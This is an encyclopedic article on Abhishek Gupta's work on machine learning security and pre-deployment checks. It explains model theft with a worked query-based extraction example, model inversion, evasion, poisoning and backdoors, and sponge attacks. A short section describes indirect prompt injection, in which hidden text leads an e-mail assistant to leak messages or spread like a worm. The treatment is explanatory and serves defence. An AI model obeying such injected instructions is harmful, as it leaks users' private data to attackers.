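# Abhishek Gupta's work on machine learning security and trustworthy deployment

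## Abhishek Gupta and the ways machine learning systems are attacked

Abhishek Gupta (1992–2024) was a machine learning engineer and writer on AI ethics who treated security as a condition of responsible AI. He worked at Microsoft, where he served on a responsible AI board. In May 2018 he launched the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit that teaches the public about AI ethics. He later became Director for Responsible AI at the Boston Consulting Group. He died on 30 September 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2024).

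Security fills a small corner of his output. Between 2018 and early 2022 Gupta published more than sixty articles, reports and submissions, alone or with others, and most of them concern ethics inside organisations, public policy or the environmental cost of computing. The security texts, in date order, are:

- the security and risk chapters of the *State of AI Ethics* reports, a digest of research and news that his institute began to publish in June 2020;
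- *Green Lighting ML* (2020), a short workshop paper with Erick Galinkin of the security company Rapid7, which calls for automated security checks before a model goes into use;
- the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), a report to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence with Gupta as its primary contact;
- the *AI Village (AIV) Response to the NIST RFI* by Travers, Nikolich and colleagues, advice on AI risk that Gupta and eight others sent in 2021 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

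None of these texts reports an experiment. Gupta argues, proposes and summarises in them, and the evidence about attacks comes from other researchers.

The full title of *Green Lighting ML* includes confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security engineers try to protect. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* explains them using an image-sharing site where a model finds and removes violent pictures. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, so that strangers cannot read private posts and outsiders cannot look inside the moderation model. Integrity means that nobody tampers with data or outputs, for instance by posting in another user's name or changing what the model counts as violent. Availability means that the service keeps running fast enough to be useful. NIST's catalogue of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,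 keeps this division but uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", as most machine learning researchers do.

### Confidentiality: model theft and model inversion

In model theft, also called model extraction, an attacker sends a model inputs, records its answers, and builds a copy from enough of these pairs. This takes only the access any customer has, so the attacker doesn't need to break in. The owner loses the model's secrecy and, if they charge by the query, some income.

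How few queries this can take is clearest for logistic regression, a simple and very common model that sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each of the input's *d* features by a weight, adds the products and a constant β, and squeezes the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))

The thief wants the *d* weights and the constant, so there are *d* + 1 unknowns. If the service returns *p* exactly, the thief can undo the squeezing:

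ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The thief can calculate the left side and chose the *x* values on the right. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknowns, and *d* + 1 independent equations settle them all. With three features, four queries are enough. In this made-up case the attacker sets every feature to zero and then switches on one at a time:

| Query (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
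|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ = 1.0 − β = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 | w₂ = −2.0 − β = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₃ = −0.5 − β = 0.5 |

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, carried out this attack on logistic regressions that they had trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time. They also attacked their own models on Amazon's live service, where 650 queries over 70 seconds produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input they tested. The size of the training set did not affect the cost of copying a model.

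Neural networks are a little harder to copy. A small one with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries before the copy agreed with it on more than 99.9% of inputs. When a service hides its confidence scores and returns only the class, copying can take up to a hundred times as many queries, but Tramèr and colleagues still extracted close copies. All of these models are tiny by present standards. For large language models in commercial use, Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers worked out the width of the network's internal layers and recovered one layer of its weights, which is far from a working copy.

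Model inversion can expose private information about people in the training data, who may never have used the service. The attacker searches for the input that makes the model most confident of a particular answer. If the model recognises faces and the answer is someone's name, that input can be a recognisable picture of the person.

The two attacks also work in sequence. Inversion through the public interface alone took about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face from a model trained to recognize 40, and would have taken about 800,000 for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted an approximate copy of the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the inversion on their own machine, where queries are free. The resulting faces looked the same as those from the original model. *Security and Privacy* reported no known cases of malicious model inversion and few public cases of model theft,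 along with a suspicion that competitors copy one another's models without anyone noticing.

### Integrity: evasion and data poisoning

An evasion attack manipulates the inputs to a trained model. The attacker takes an ordinary input *x* and looks for a change δ that a person would hardly notice but that makes the model *f* return the answer *o* that the attacker wants, so that f(x + δ) = o. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. On the image-sharing site, it would be a picture that any human sees as a call to violence but that the model lets through. Such inputs exist because the model learns only an approximation of the boundary between violent and harmless images. The attacker looks for places where that approximation is wrong.

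An attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate the most promising change to an input. An attacker without that knowledge can try small random changes and keep those that push the confidence score the right way, or can first steal a copy of the model. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, explains that stealing a copy works because different models tend to make the same mistakes, so an adversarial example that fools the copy will often fool the original. For the same reason, he gives little credit to defences that rely on keeping a model's design secret.

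Sources disagree about how much harm evasion does in practice. Spammers have misspelt words to get past filters since the early days of e-mail, but according to *Security and Privacy*, nearly all the sophisticated cases, such as stickers that make a model misread a traffic sign, come from academics who wanted to show that the attack was possible. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, say that attackers' methods and the damage they do are growing steadily. Both accounts can be right, because Vassilev and colleagues base their claim on demonstrations under real conditions, which researchers as well as criminals can stage.

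Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker has to influence some of the training data, which is often easy because many services train on their users' behaviour. Someone who wants a certain picture removed from the image-sharing site could upload several similar ones and flag them as violent from other accounts, so that the next version of the model classifies the target as violent too. In a variant called a backdoor, the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and later uses it to get the desired answer from the model. A crude real case is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from conversations. Within a day, users had taught it to produce antisemitic statements.

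Poisoning is an attack on integrity when the attacker wants the model to give a particular wrong answer. If the attacker instead ruins the model's overall accuracy, the service becomes useless, so the attack is on availability.

### Availability: inputs that waste computation

Until 2020, researchers had concentrated on the first two goals. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned to the third and described what they believed to be the first denial-of-service attack on a system's machine learning component. A sponge example is an input that makes the model use excessive time and energy. Even if the model's answer is correct, the attack can make a server unresponsive, drain a phone battery or delay a decision in a vehicle.

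The attack works because two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. Language models split text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and common words need few of them. In the paper's example, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, the same word with one typo becomes seven, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes becomes sixteen. More input tokens, and especially more output tokens, mean more passes through the network. A second weakness is in hardware that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, because an input that leaves few zeros inside the network removes that saving.

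Shumailov and colleagues considered three attackers. The first knows the model's internals, the second can only send queries and time the answers, and the third cannot measure anything and has to reuse sponges found on other models. They used a genetic algorithm to find sponges for language models. They started with random sentences, measured how much energy or time the model needed to process each one, and kept the tenth that needed the most. They then combined parts of these into new sentences, made a few random changes, and repeated the cycle up to a thousand times.

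The results varied widely by task. With inputs of length 15, sponges raised the energy use of one English-to-German translation model almost 28-fold and its response time 24-fold. At the same length, they raised the energy use of a model that classifies sentences as grammatical or not by 11%. A sponge can make a translation model produce a very long output, but a classifier's output is short whatever the input. Image models also slowed down, but less. The third attacker, working blind, typically achieved a two- to threefold increase.

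The team then tried Microsoft's public Azure translator without knowing anything about its design. Inputs of 50 characters increased the response time by a factor of as much as 6,000, from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, and some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. That increase was the worst case from four runs. The service let them send around 200,000 queries in all, and they assumed in their threat model that nobody limits the query rate. They reported the weakness to Microsoft and proposed a simple defence, which is to limit the computing resources any single input can use.

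Gupta's institute soon summarized the work in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes two later variants of the attack. In one, the attacker poisons the training data so that the trained model wastes energy on every input. In the other, the attacker directly alters the weights of a trained model. NIST now lists energy-latency attacks as a standard threat to availability.

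### Instructions hidden in text

The main attack on today's language models, which Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, had no name in the vocabulary of 2020. The attacker places instructions in something the model will read on a user's behalf, such as a web page, a shared document or an incoming e-mail, without touching the model or its training data. The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text through the same channel, and has no dependable way to tell them apart.

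Hidden text can threaten all three goals at once. It can make an e-mail assistant forward private messages to the attacker, make a search assistant summarize its sources falsely, or make the model do a long, pointless task before it answers. An injected e-mail could even make the assistant send copies of that e-mail to everyone in the address book, and so spread like a computer worm. An injection can do more harm when the model can run programs or use other tools. Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions and add filters that look for injected text, but Vassilev and colleagues judge that none of this gives full protection. They advise designers to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and to restrict what the model can reach.

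### From notebook to production

Work on a model usually begins in a notebook, a document in which a data scientist writes short pieces of code, runs them one at a time and sees each result underneath. The pieces can run in any order, so a colleague who reruns them from the top may get a different model. Once the model performs well, the data scientist saves it as a file and hands it off to other engineers, who put it on servers, build the interface that customers will query and keep the service running under load. Gupta and Galinkin observe that these engineers know general security practice but often do not know the threats specific to machine learning. Yet they make some of the choices that affect how easily a model can be attacked. For example, whether the interface returns an exact probability or only a class can change the number of queries needed to steal the model by a factor of a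 hundred.

In ordinary software development, continuous integration runs a set of tests on every change a programmer submits and shows at once whether they passed. Many open-source projects also display the result on their front page as a status badge, a small coloured mark.

Machine learning teams have tended to rely on documents instead. The best known is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is a short standard description of what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Somebody has to write the card by hand, and the engineer who receives the model has to find time to read it.

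## The 2020 paper: automated security checks before a model is deployed

Gupta and Galinkin wrote *Green Lighting ML* for a July 2020 workshop on deploying and monitoring machine learning systems at ICML, one of the field's main conferences. The organisers had asked for short statements of unsolved problems alongside ordinary research papers. Galinkin presented this paper as one of six on a panel, according to ICML's *Open Problems Panel* (2020). It is about two pages long. It sets out a problem and a direction but leaves the building and testing for later, largely because of the short format.

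### From unread documents to a green light

Gupta and Galinkin begin by arguing that the engineers who deploy a model often know less than its builders about its details, and so about its possible weak points. Documents could pass on this knowledge, and by 2020 researchers had proposed several standard ones, including model cards for models and datasheets for data sets. Gupta and Galinkin ask why few teams used these proposals, even though other researchers cited them widely.

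The authors offer what they call a hypothesis about why some teams don't write these documents. They suggest that writing them takes too much manual work, that readers gain little because the documents follow no common standard and people disagree about their purpose, and that nobody enforces them. The authors cite a 2001 conference paper on software documentation as support, but give no figures on how many teams write model cards or why the others don't.

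Other explanations fit just as well. A company may prefer not to record its model's weaknesses, and a tool that makes recording them easier won't change that. The causes that Gupta and Galinkin name also need different solutions. Automation reduces the work of running a check, but it won't stop a model that fails from being deployed unless somebody sets up the software to reject it, a step they don't discuss.

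Gupta and Galinkin propose moving the checks into tools that teams already use. They name MLflow, an open-source program that records training runs and stores the resulting models, and Deon, a tool for handling ethical concerns that they describe as semi-automated. The result should appear as a simple signal, like the "blue lights and green boxes" of continuous integration. They predict that developers and customers will act on an easy-to-read signal but would not work through a document.

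Deon is an odd choice of example because it runs no tests. According to DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, the tool writes a list of questions into a project file for the team to discuss. The default list has 21 questions, one of them on securing data and none on attacks against the model. Deon also offers a badge that anyone can paste into a project's front page, even if the team hasn't discussed any of the questions. The tool therefore automates the easy step of producing a blank form and leaves people the manual work that, under the hypothesis, they will avoid.

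### Development, deployment and the missing risk score

Gupta and Galinkin divide weaknesses by where they arise. Those from development are faults in the model itself that its builder has not fixed, which they describe as often unknown, hard to test for and hard to exploit. They suggest automated tests, or an algorithmic impact assessment (a structured review of the harm a system could do), to help the team decide whether to build a defence into the model or into the software around it. But an automated test looks for a fault that somebody has already described, so it will not find the faults they call unknown.

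They believe many weaknesses arise only at deployment, where engineers concentrate on keeping the service running and able to grow. For example, they say few model interfaces check anything about an input except its dimensions. They don't count the weaknesses that arise only at deployment or those that arise earlier. They cite a 1996 handbook of software reliability for the claim that notebooks make results hard to reproduce. The claim may well be true, but the handbook can't support it because it was published long before the notebooks that data scientists now use.

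Because of this division, some risks depend on both the builder and the deployer, a consequence the authors don't spell out. For example, how fast a thief can copy a model depends partly on whether the interface returns exact probabilities, and the deployer may decide that after the model has passed the builder's checks. The results of those checks would then apply to a different system from the one customers can query.

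The proposed framework is meant to achieve universal adoption, set standards that let people compare systems, and draw a community into working out good security practice. Some evidence suggests that making checks visible could help adoption. In *Heard It through the Gitvine*, Lamba, Trockman and colleagues (2020) found that how easily open-source projects could see others using a tool influenced their choice of tools.

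Comparison requires a common measure, but Gupta and Galinkin leave this "risk scoring" to future work, along with a prototype and trials in a few early organisations. They don't say what would go into the score, how to weigh model theft against evasion, or what score should stop a release. They also say little about the three goals in the paper's title. They mention confidentiality, integrity and availability together in one sentence of the conclusion, and don't link any proposed check to any of them.

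### What the survey of 28 organisations found

To illustrate how poor security practice was, Gupta and Galinkin report that 22 of 28 companies "did nothing" to secure their machine learning systems. The figure comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft study that *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) describes as the first of its kind. The Microsoft team interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, though in some places one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten worked in cybersecurity. Four were government bodies, so not all 28 were companies.

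The quotation simplifies the survey's figures. When asked whether they secured their machine learning systems, 22 organisations said no and three said yes. Three government bodies gave no usable answer, so the proper figure is 22 of 25. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe the 22 as lacking the right tools and looking for guidance, which is a weaker claim than saying they did nothing. In their introduction, they say 25 of 28 lacked the right tools, apparently adding the three that gave no usable answer. Galinkin later cited the same survey as showing that three of 28 organisations carried out security assessments.

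Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries already resisted such attacks. These results are more worrying because the sample leaned towards organisations that care about security, but the sample was also small, left out startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe.

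The survey supports the paper's claim that security staff find these threats unfamiliar, but it doesn't test the documentation hypothesis or compare organisations where different people build and deploy models with those where the same people do both. Ten of the 28 organisations relied on machine learning services from companies such as Amazon or Google, and some expected the provider to handle security. In these cases, the hand-off is between companies, and the customer may be unable to check the model's internals.

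The survey also weakens the paper's choice of example. Gupta and Galinkin illustrate the lack of protection with adversarial examples. Asked which attack would hurt them most, the organisations chose data poisoning ten times and model theft six times, and adversarial examples only twice. (The tallies add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so they contain a small error somewhere.)

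Siva Kumar and colleagues had proposed much of this remedy five months earlier. They wanted attack tests built into continuous integration, and a severity score for machine learning vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software, though they admitted that nobody knew how to calculate such a score. They also said the existing open-source test tools needed extending to model theft and model inversion, so a team in 2020 could not have used those tools alone to check for everything Gupta and Galinkin worried about. Gupta and Galinkin add an explanation of why documents fail and the idea of a visible pass signal.

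### What status badges signal

They rely on a study of npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, for the pass signal. In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, Trockman, Zhou and colleagues (2018) examined 294,941 packages and found at least one badge on 46% of them. Their survey of developers received 89 replies. Of the maintainers, who run packages and display the badges, 88% considered badges a sign of quality. Among contributors, who only send in occasional changes and are the badges' intended readers, 53% agreed, and 61% denied that badges affected their decision to contribute.

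Trockman and colleagues then tested whether the badges were accurate. They compared packages with and without badges, checked whether a badge told visitors anything they couldn't already see, and followed packages for nine months before and after the first badge appeared. Badges for automated quality checks were generally accurate. The researchers could detect no tests in about 39% of all packages, but they found some in 93.5% of packages with such a badge. After a package adopted one, the share of outside contributions that included tests rose by 23% on average, then slowly declined.

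Badges that show the result of an analysis were more reliable than badges that only state an intention. This supports the kind of check that Gupta and Galinkin want and counts against Deon's badge. But badges could add little information. For example, in a model predicting whether all of a package's dependencies (the other packages it relies on) were up to date, adding badges raised the share of variation explained from 17.3% to 17.4%.

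The npm study is weak evidence about machine learning security. Trockman and colleagues did not establish that badges cause better practice, because a team often adds a badge during a general clean-up. They also compared packages that display a badge with packages that don't, regardless of whether the badge showed a pass or a failure. A test of ordinary code usually has a known right answer, but nobody has a complete list of the inputs an attacker might try on a model.

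### A worked example: testing for memorised secrets

In *Green Lighting ML*, Gupta and Galinkin mention one existing measure that could contribute to a risk score, and call its focus extremely limited. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) devised it in *The Secret Sharer* to test whether a text-generating model has memorised rare secrets in its training data. The following check illustrates how a team could use the measure, but Gupta and Galinkin did not specify anything like it.

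The builder makes up a sentence with a blank, such as "The door code is ____", where four digits fill the blank. That gives 10,000 candidates. The builder picks one code at random, plants the completed sentence in the training data and trains the model as usual. The test program then works out how probable the model considers each of the 10,000 sentences and sorts them, most probable first. The true code's position in that list is its rank, and its exposure is:

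exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list. To get a pass or fail, the team has to choose a limit:

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits | Limit of 5 bits | Limit of 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | fail | fail |
| 10 | 9.97 | fail | pass |
| 100 | 6.64 | fail | pass |
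| 1,000 | 3.32 | pass | pass |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | pass | pass |

With the limit at 10 bits, a model that ranks the true code tenth passes the check, even though a burglar with ten tries would get in. A limit of 5 bits catches that case but causes false alarms. A model that has learned nothing about the code will rank it among the top 312 by chance about 3% of the time. If the team plants ten codes, at least one will trigger a false alarm in about 27% of runs on such a model.

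Experiments only partly help in choosing the limit. With about a billion candidates, where the maximum exposure is 30 bits, Carlini and colleagues always extracted the secret when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. (Their estimate can exceed the true maximum.) This suggests a limit near the top of the scale for an attacker who, like their extraction program, has to find the single most probable sequence. The burglar only needs the code to be among the first ten, so the limit may need to be lower.

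A single exposure limit also cannot suit every model. An exposure of 13.29 bits means complete memorisation when there are 10,000 candidates, but with a billion candidates it puts the secret at about rank 100,000. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses the formula, repeats the warning that values depend on the candidate set. The number of times the secret appears also matters; an English-to-Vietnamese translation model fully memorised a planted number that occurred four times. Scores from two companies are therefore comparable only if both use the same kind of secret and plant it equally often. Gupta and Galinkin ask in general terms for standard definitions, which would have to specify details like these.

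Carlini and colleagues showed that the test is practical for a real product by applying it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in e-mails, which learned from the messages of millions of users. They planted secrets between one and 10,000 times and trained the full model on 32 graphics processors. Very rare secrets left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 copies raised the exposure only to 10 bits, far too little for extraction. Other researchers have since applied the measure beyond text, for instance to models that predict where people will travel, in *Secrets Everywhere* (2026). But each run of the test involves training a model, which makes it harder to fit into continuous integration, where every small change is normally tested.

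The check would also cover only one threat to confidentiality, so a model that passes may still be easy to steal, fool, poison or slow down. An engineer who receives only a finished model can't run the check, because they have no planted secret to look for. The builder must run it and pass on the result, so the engineer still has to trust the builder's report.

### When a pass misleads

A more serious objection is that defences can pass their authors' tests and still fail. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which Gupta and Galinkin cite only to show that people are well aware of adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all meant to withstand an attacker who knows the model's internals. Seven appeared strong because of a flaw in the testing. New attacks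 defeated six of those completely and one partially, under the conditions the defences' authors had chosen.

The flaw concerns the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Some defences made the gradient calculation fail without making the model any harder to fool. One team, for example, altered every picture before the model classified it, using methods such as JPEG compression, which give the attacker no usable gradient. In the team's own tests, the strongest versions of this defence kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero. They ran the alterations as normal but calculated the gradient as if the alterations had changed nothing, a fair approximation since the altered picture looks almost the same. Where an alteration was random, they averaged the gradient over many random versions.

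Another case is directly relevant to risk scores, because anyone comparing the published results would have chosen the weaker of two defences. One defence combined a new way of encoding pixels with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. It scored 80% in its published test but 30% under the better attack, while adversarial training alone stayed at about 50%.

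These specialists were testing their own work for expert reviewers, and a fixed set of attacks in a company's release software is unlikely to do better. Those attacks are also chosen before the model exists and are the same for everyone, whereas Athalye and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after seeing the finished defence. Once passing an automatic check affects sales, teams will have a reason to tune their models to it. Trockman and colleagues warn of the same problem with badges for test coverage, which can tempt developers to write tests only to raise the number.

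Gupta and Galinkin note that few teams adopt defences against adversarial examples, and treat this as a problem of friction. The finding that seven of nine new defences did not work as advertised also offers a different explanation, that some of those teams may have been right to wait.

The best defence of automated checks is that an easy, partial check may be more useful than a thorough one that nobody runs. Most organisations in the survey had neither a weak test nor an expert evaluation. Siva Kumar and colleagues defend imperfect measures on similar grounds, citing Microsoft's secure development process, which grew out of a two-month halt to new software in 2002 while the company fixed known security bugs. The process never caught every bug, but reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, though other changes between the two versions may account for part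 of the drop. Checks for some of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list would also be easy to automate. For instance, a test is probably broken if an attacker without access to the model's internals does better than one with access.

This reply works only if people take a pass to mean only that the model passed those particular tests, but a green light is attractive because people don't have to interpret it. Athalye and colleagues ask for specific claims, such as a stated accuracy against changes of a given size by an attacker with given knowledge. A badge could include such a claim, but it would take longer to understand than a green box and so lose some of the convenience that Gupta and Galinkin were counting on.

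Galinkin's own follow-up, *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022), relied more on people. It proposed design reviews, sessions to imagine possible harms, and penetration tests, in which a trusted team attacks the whole system as deployed. Galinkin brought back model cards as part of the design review in more experienced organisations, though he still called such documentation "cumbersome and manual". He conceded that most organisations lacked the skills for all this, and named automation as future work.

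## Security in Gupta's reports and policy submissions on responsible AI

Gupta and Galinkin wrote *Green Lighting ML* for engineers. Over the following year or so, Gupta wrote about machine learning security for people who work on AI ethics and for two US government bodies. These later texts contain little technical detail, but unlike the paper, they discuss how security relates to other aims of responsible AI such as fairness, privacy and openness.

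### The State of AI Ethics reports

In his opening remarks to the risk chapter of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), Gupta complained that discussions of AI ethics gave machine learning security "very little attention". He wrote that people in the field discussed risk mainly as a matter of managing an organisation and its reputation, and he wanted them to consider cybersecurity and physical security too.

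His institute's reports partly support him. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020), the chapter on security and risk takes up 13 of about 120 pages. The October report's chapter takes up ten of about 155, and several of its items concern other matters, such as whether people understand the explanations AI systems give. These page counts slightly understate the coverage, because the October report's privacy chapter also includes a seven-page summary of a paper by Papernot and others on security and privacy in machine learning.

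The institute's longer security summaries in June covered the Microsoft survey of 28 organisations and a paper on the politics of defending models. Its summary of the survey began with "mounting evidence" that organisations took attacks on their models seriously. Gupta and Galinkin were less hopeful when they cited the same survey a month later.

In October the institute paired *Sponge Examples* with an older paper on evasion by Battista Biggio and others. Biggio's team compared an attacker who knows everything about a model with one who has to train a substitute on similar data. Both attackers could get malicious PDF files past one common type of classifier by adding as few as five objects to a file. Neural networks were more resistant to the simplest version of the attack.

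In his remarks on that chapter, Gupta blurs the distinction between several kinds of attack when he writes of mounting evasion attacks through "mechanisms like data poisoning, model inversion, model dumping". These are normally treated as distinct, and the institute had done so in June, when it summarised a paper that classed model inversion as a leak of information and treated poisoning and evasion as two separate ways to change a model's behaviour. Gupta's wording is partly defensible, because an attacker who plants a backdoor during training does use it later through the inputs. But model inversion doesn't make a model misclassify anything. It also needs a different defence from poisoning, because preventing it means controlling what the model reveals rather than what data it is trained on.

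In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021), Gupta called risk and security "pervasive and fundamental issues" and said they would be critical to winning people's trust in AI. He gives no evidence for the link with trust, and it is weaker than it looks. Good security makes a system more deserving of trust, but it doesn't necessarily make people trust it. People lose trust after failures they hear about. Someone who steals a model leaves the service running normally, and someone who extracts private data has no reason to announce it, so a company with poor security could keep its customers' trust for years.

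For the same chapter, Gupta summarised a paper by Will Hunt on AI safety in aviation. Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found little sign that competition would push companies into using AI before it was safe. Crashes are public, and one company's crash makes passengers nervous about all the others, so companies are unusually open about their mistakes and avoid competing on safety. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines protested and Airbus retracted it. Few attacks on models are as visible as a plane crash, so the same incentives may not apply to machine learning security.

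The other long summary in January was Galinkin's, of *The Secret Sharer*, and it covers the defences that Carlini and colleagues tried against memorised secrets. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence, stopped extraction in every case but made the model less accurate. Removing secrets from the data beforehand missed some of them, and several standard training techniques made no real difference. (Galinkin writes in one sentence that extraction is hard when exposure is high, and soon afterwards that highly exposed secrets came out quickly. The second statement is the correct one.)

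Gupta called most of these measures stopgaps and argued that developers should rethink how they "scoop up data." *Green Lighting ML* proposes a different remedy, an automatic check before deployment, which comes too late to influence what data a company collects.

The institute continued to cover attacks on models after this. For example, Krueger (2022) summarised a review of the research for the institute's website in *A survey on adversarial attacks and defences*.

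### Security methods for ethical problems

*Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* uses security mainly as a source of methods. On 13 January 2021, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute submitted the report to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress. The report comments on the commission's recommendations for government agencies and draws on a public workshop from September 2020.

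Gupta opens by arguing that agencies will adopt responsible practices only if these cause engineers little friction, if the people affected support them, and if somebody turns abstract standards into practical steps. He cites *Green Lighting ML* as his example of reducing friction. After some thirty general comments, the institute proposes a framework with four parts:

- **An information exchange.** Agencies record which techniques they tried, on what kind of system, and whether they worked. Engineers subscribe to the topics they need.
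- **The Three Ways of Responsible AI.** The name adapts a set of principles from DevOps, an approach that brings together the people who write software and those who run it. Teams hold each other accountable, give feedback that is "fast, visible, and accurate", and keep learning.
- **A risk-prioritization matrix.** Teams rank possible failures by likelihood and severity.
- **The right level of complexity.** Developers see a few options at first and more as a project advances, so that they don't have to choose between dozens of tools with little to go on.

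The exchange depends on engineers filling in templates, which the institute compares to model cards and datasheets. Few teams bothered to write those documents, according to Gupta and Galinkin. To address this, the institute now proposes that engineers answer only a few questions at each stage in their project-management software, and that managers gradually make this work part of staff evaluations. The second measure gives staff a reason to comply, which the 2020 paper did not.

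The matrix comes straight from cybersecurity. The institute doesn't define its scales or say how to combine them, but teams that use such matrices often score both from 1 to 5 and multiply. The following made-up example is for an agency that uses a model to rank benefit claims, with likelihood estimated from cases that other agencies have recorded:

| Possible failure | Recorded cases | Likelihood | Severity | Product |
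|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is less accurate for one ethnic group | 14 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Staff accept wrong rankings without checking | 9 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Claimants word their forms to fool the model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Outsider poisons the training data | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The agency would deal with bias first, which seems sensible, but it would deal with poisoning last, even though organisations in the Microsoft survey feared that attack most. The institute wants the matrix to be "empirically-driven". Past cases are a reasonable guide to accidental failures but a poor guide to attacks, because unnoticed thefts go unrecorded and an attacker may choose a method precisely because the agency has ignored it. A matrix based on past cases will therefore tend to rank security too low.

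Gupta's institute also wants a database of ethical failures modelled on CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, so that agencies can use solutions others have found. CVE works well for ordinary software because an entry can name a product and its affected versions, which lets users check whether they are running one of them. A biased or easily fooled model is harder to describe that way. In its June 2020 summary of the Microsoft survey, the institute had already noted that nobody knew how to scan machine learning systems for a newly reported weakness.

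The institute borrows measures of progress from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Its main example is mean time to recovery, the average time a team takes to restore a service after a failure. Applied to ethics, this might measure how quickly a team that learns of bias in a language model can release a corrected version, update the customers who rely on it and send them guidance.

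Recovery time depends heavily on when counting starts. Engineers usually notice a server outage within minutes, but a biased model could be in use for 300 days before anyone complains. If the team then fixes it in two days, the recovery time is 2 days from the complaint but 302 days from the start of the harm. The institute says it wants to measure detection as well as repair, so the longer figure is the relevant one. If an attack leaves no trace, though, the team may never learn when it began.

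Two of the general comments concern security more directly. The institute recommends a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, because it believes AI systems smooth out small errors but make large, unexpected ones more likely. It also asks for clear ways to switch off a failing system, with backup modes that work without the model. These would limit the damage from attacks as well as accidents. Backup modes require people who can take over, and elsewhere the institute cites Air France flight 447, whose crew was unprepared when the autopilot disengaged.

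Twitter ran a bug bounty for ethical problems in August 2021. Rumman Chowdhury announced the contest and presented its results at the hacker conference DEF CON, according to the schedule of the AI Village (2021), a community of hackers and data scientists that organises talks there. Gupta gave a half-hour talk at the same event. We Count's *Stasis in AI Ethics* summarises his argument that AI ethics had stalled because people were not putting its theoretical advances into practice.

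### The AI Village's advice to NIST

Gupta and Galinkin were among the nine people who signed the AI Village's 2021 advice to NIST, which was planning a framework for managing AI risk. The other signatories included university researchers and a member of Nvidia's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The text doesn't identify who wrote which part, so its positions are those of the group.

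Travers and colleagues describe security as "a horizontal concern spanning all other attributes" and therefore foundational. They also argue for concentrating on it because a framework that covers too much may lose its focus. They also say it isn't clear who should create and run an organisation's risk framework, because security, IT, data science, product and compliance teams each have some responsibility for AI risk. They want NIST to describe a standard AI team with roles dedicated to security.

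The group asks NIST to prioritise risks that organisations face today. It argues that academic papers often describe attacks that would work only under unrealistic assumptions, and that NIST should list these attacks separately and estimate how likely the assumptions are to come true. This would stop a company from spending its budget on defences against stickers that fool traffic-sign readers while customers copy its model. The drawback is that attacks can move quickly between the two lists. Hidden instructions in web pages and e-mails, now the main attack on language models, would have been on neither list in 2021.

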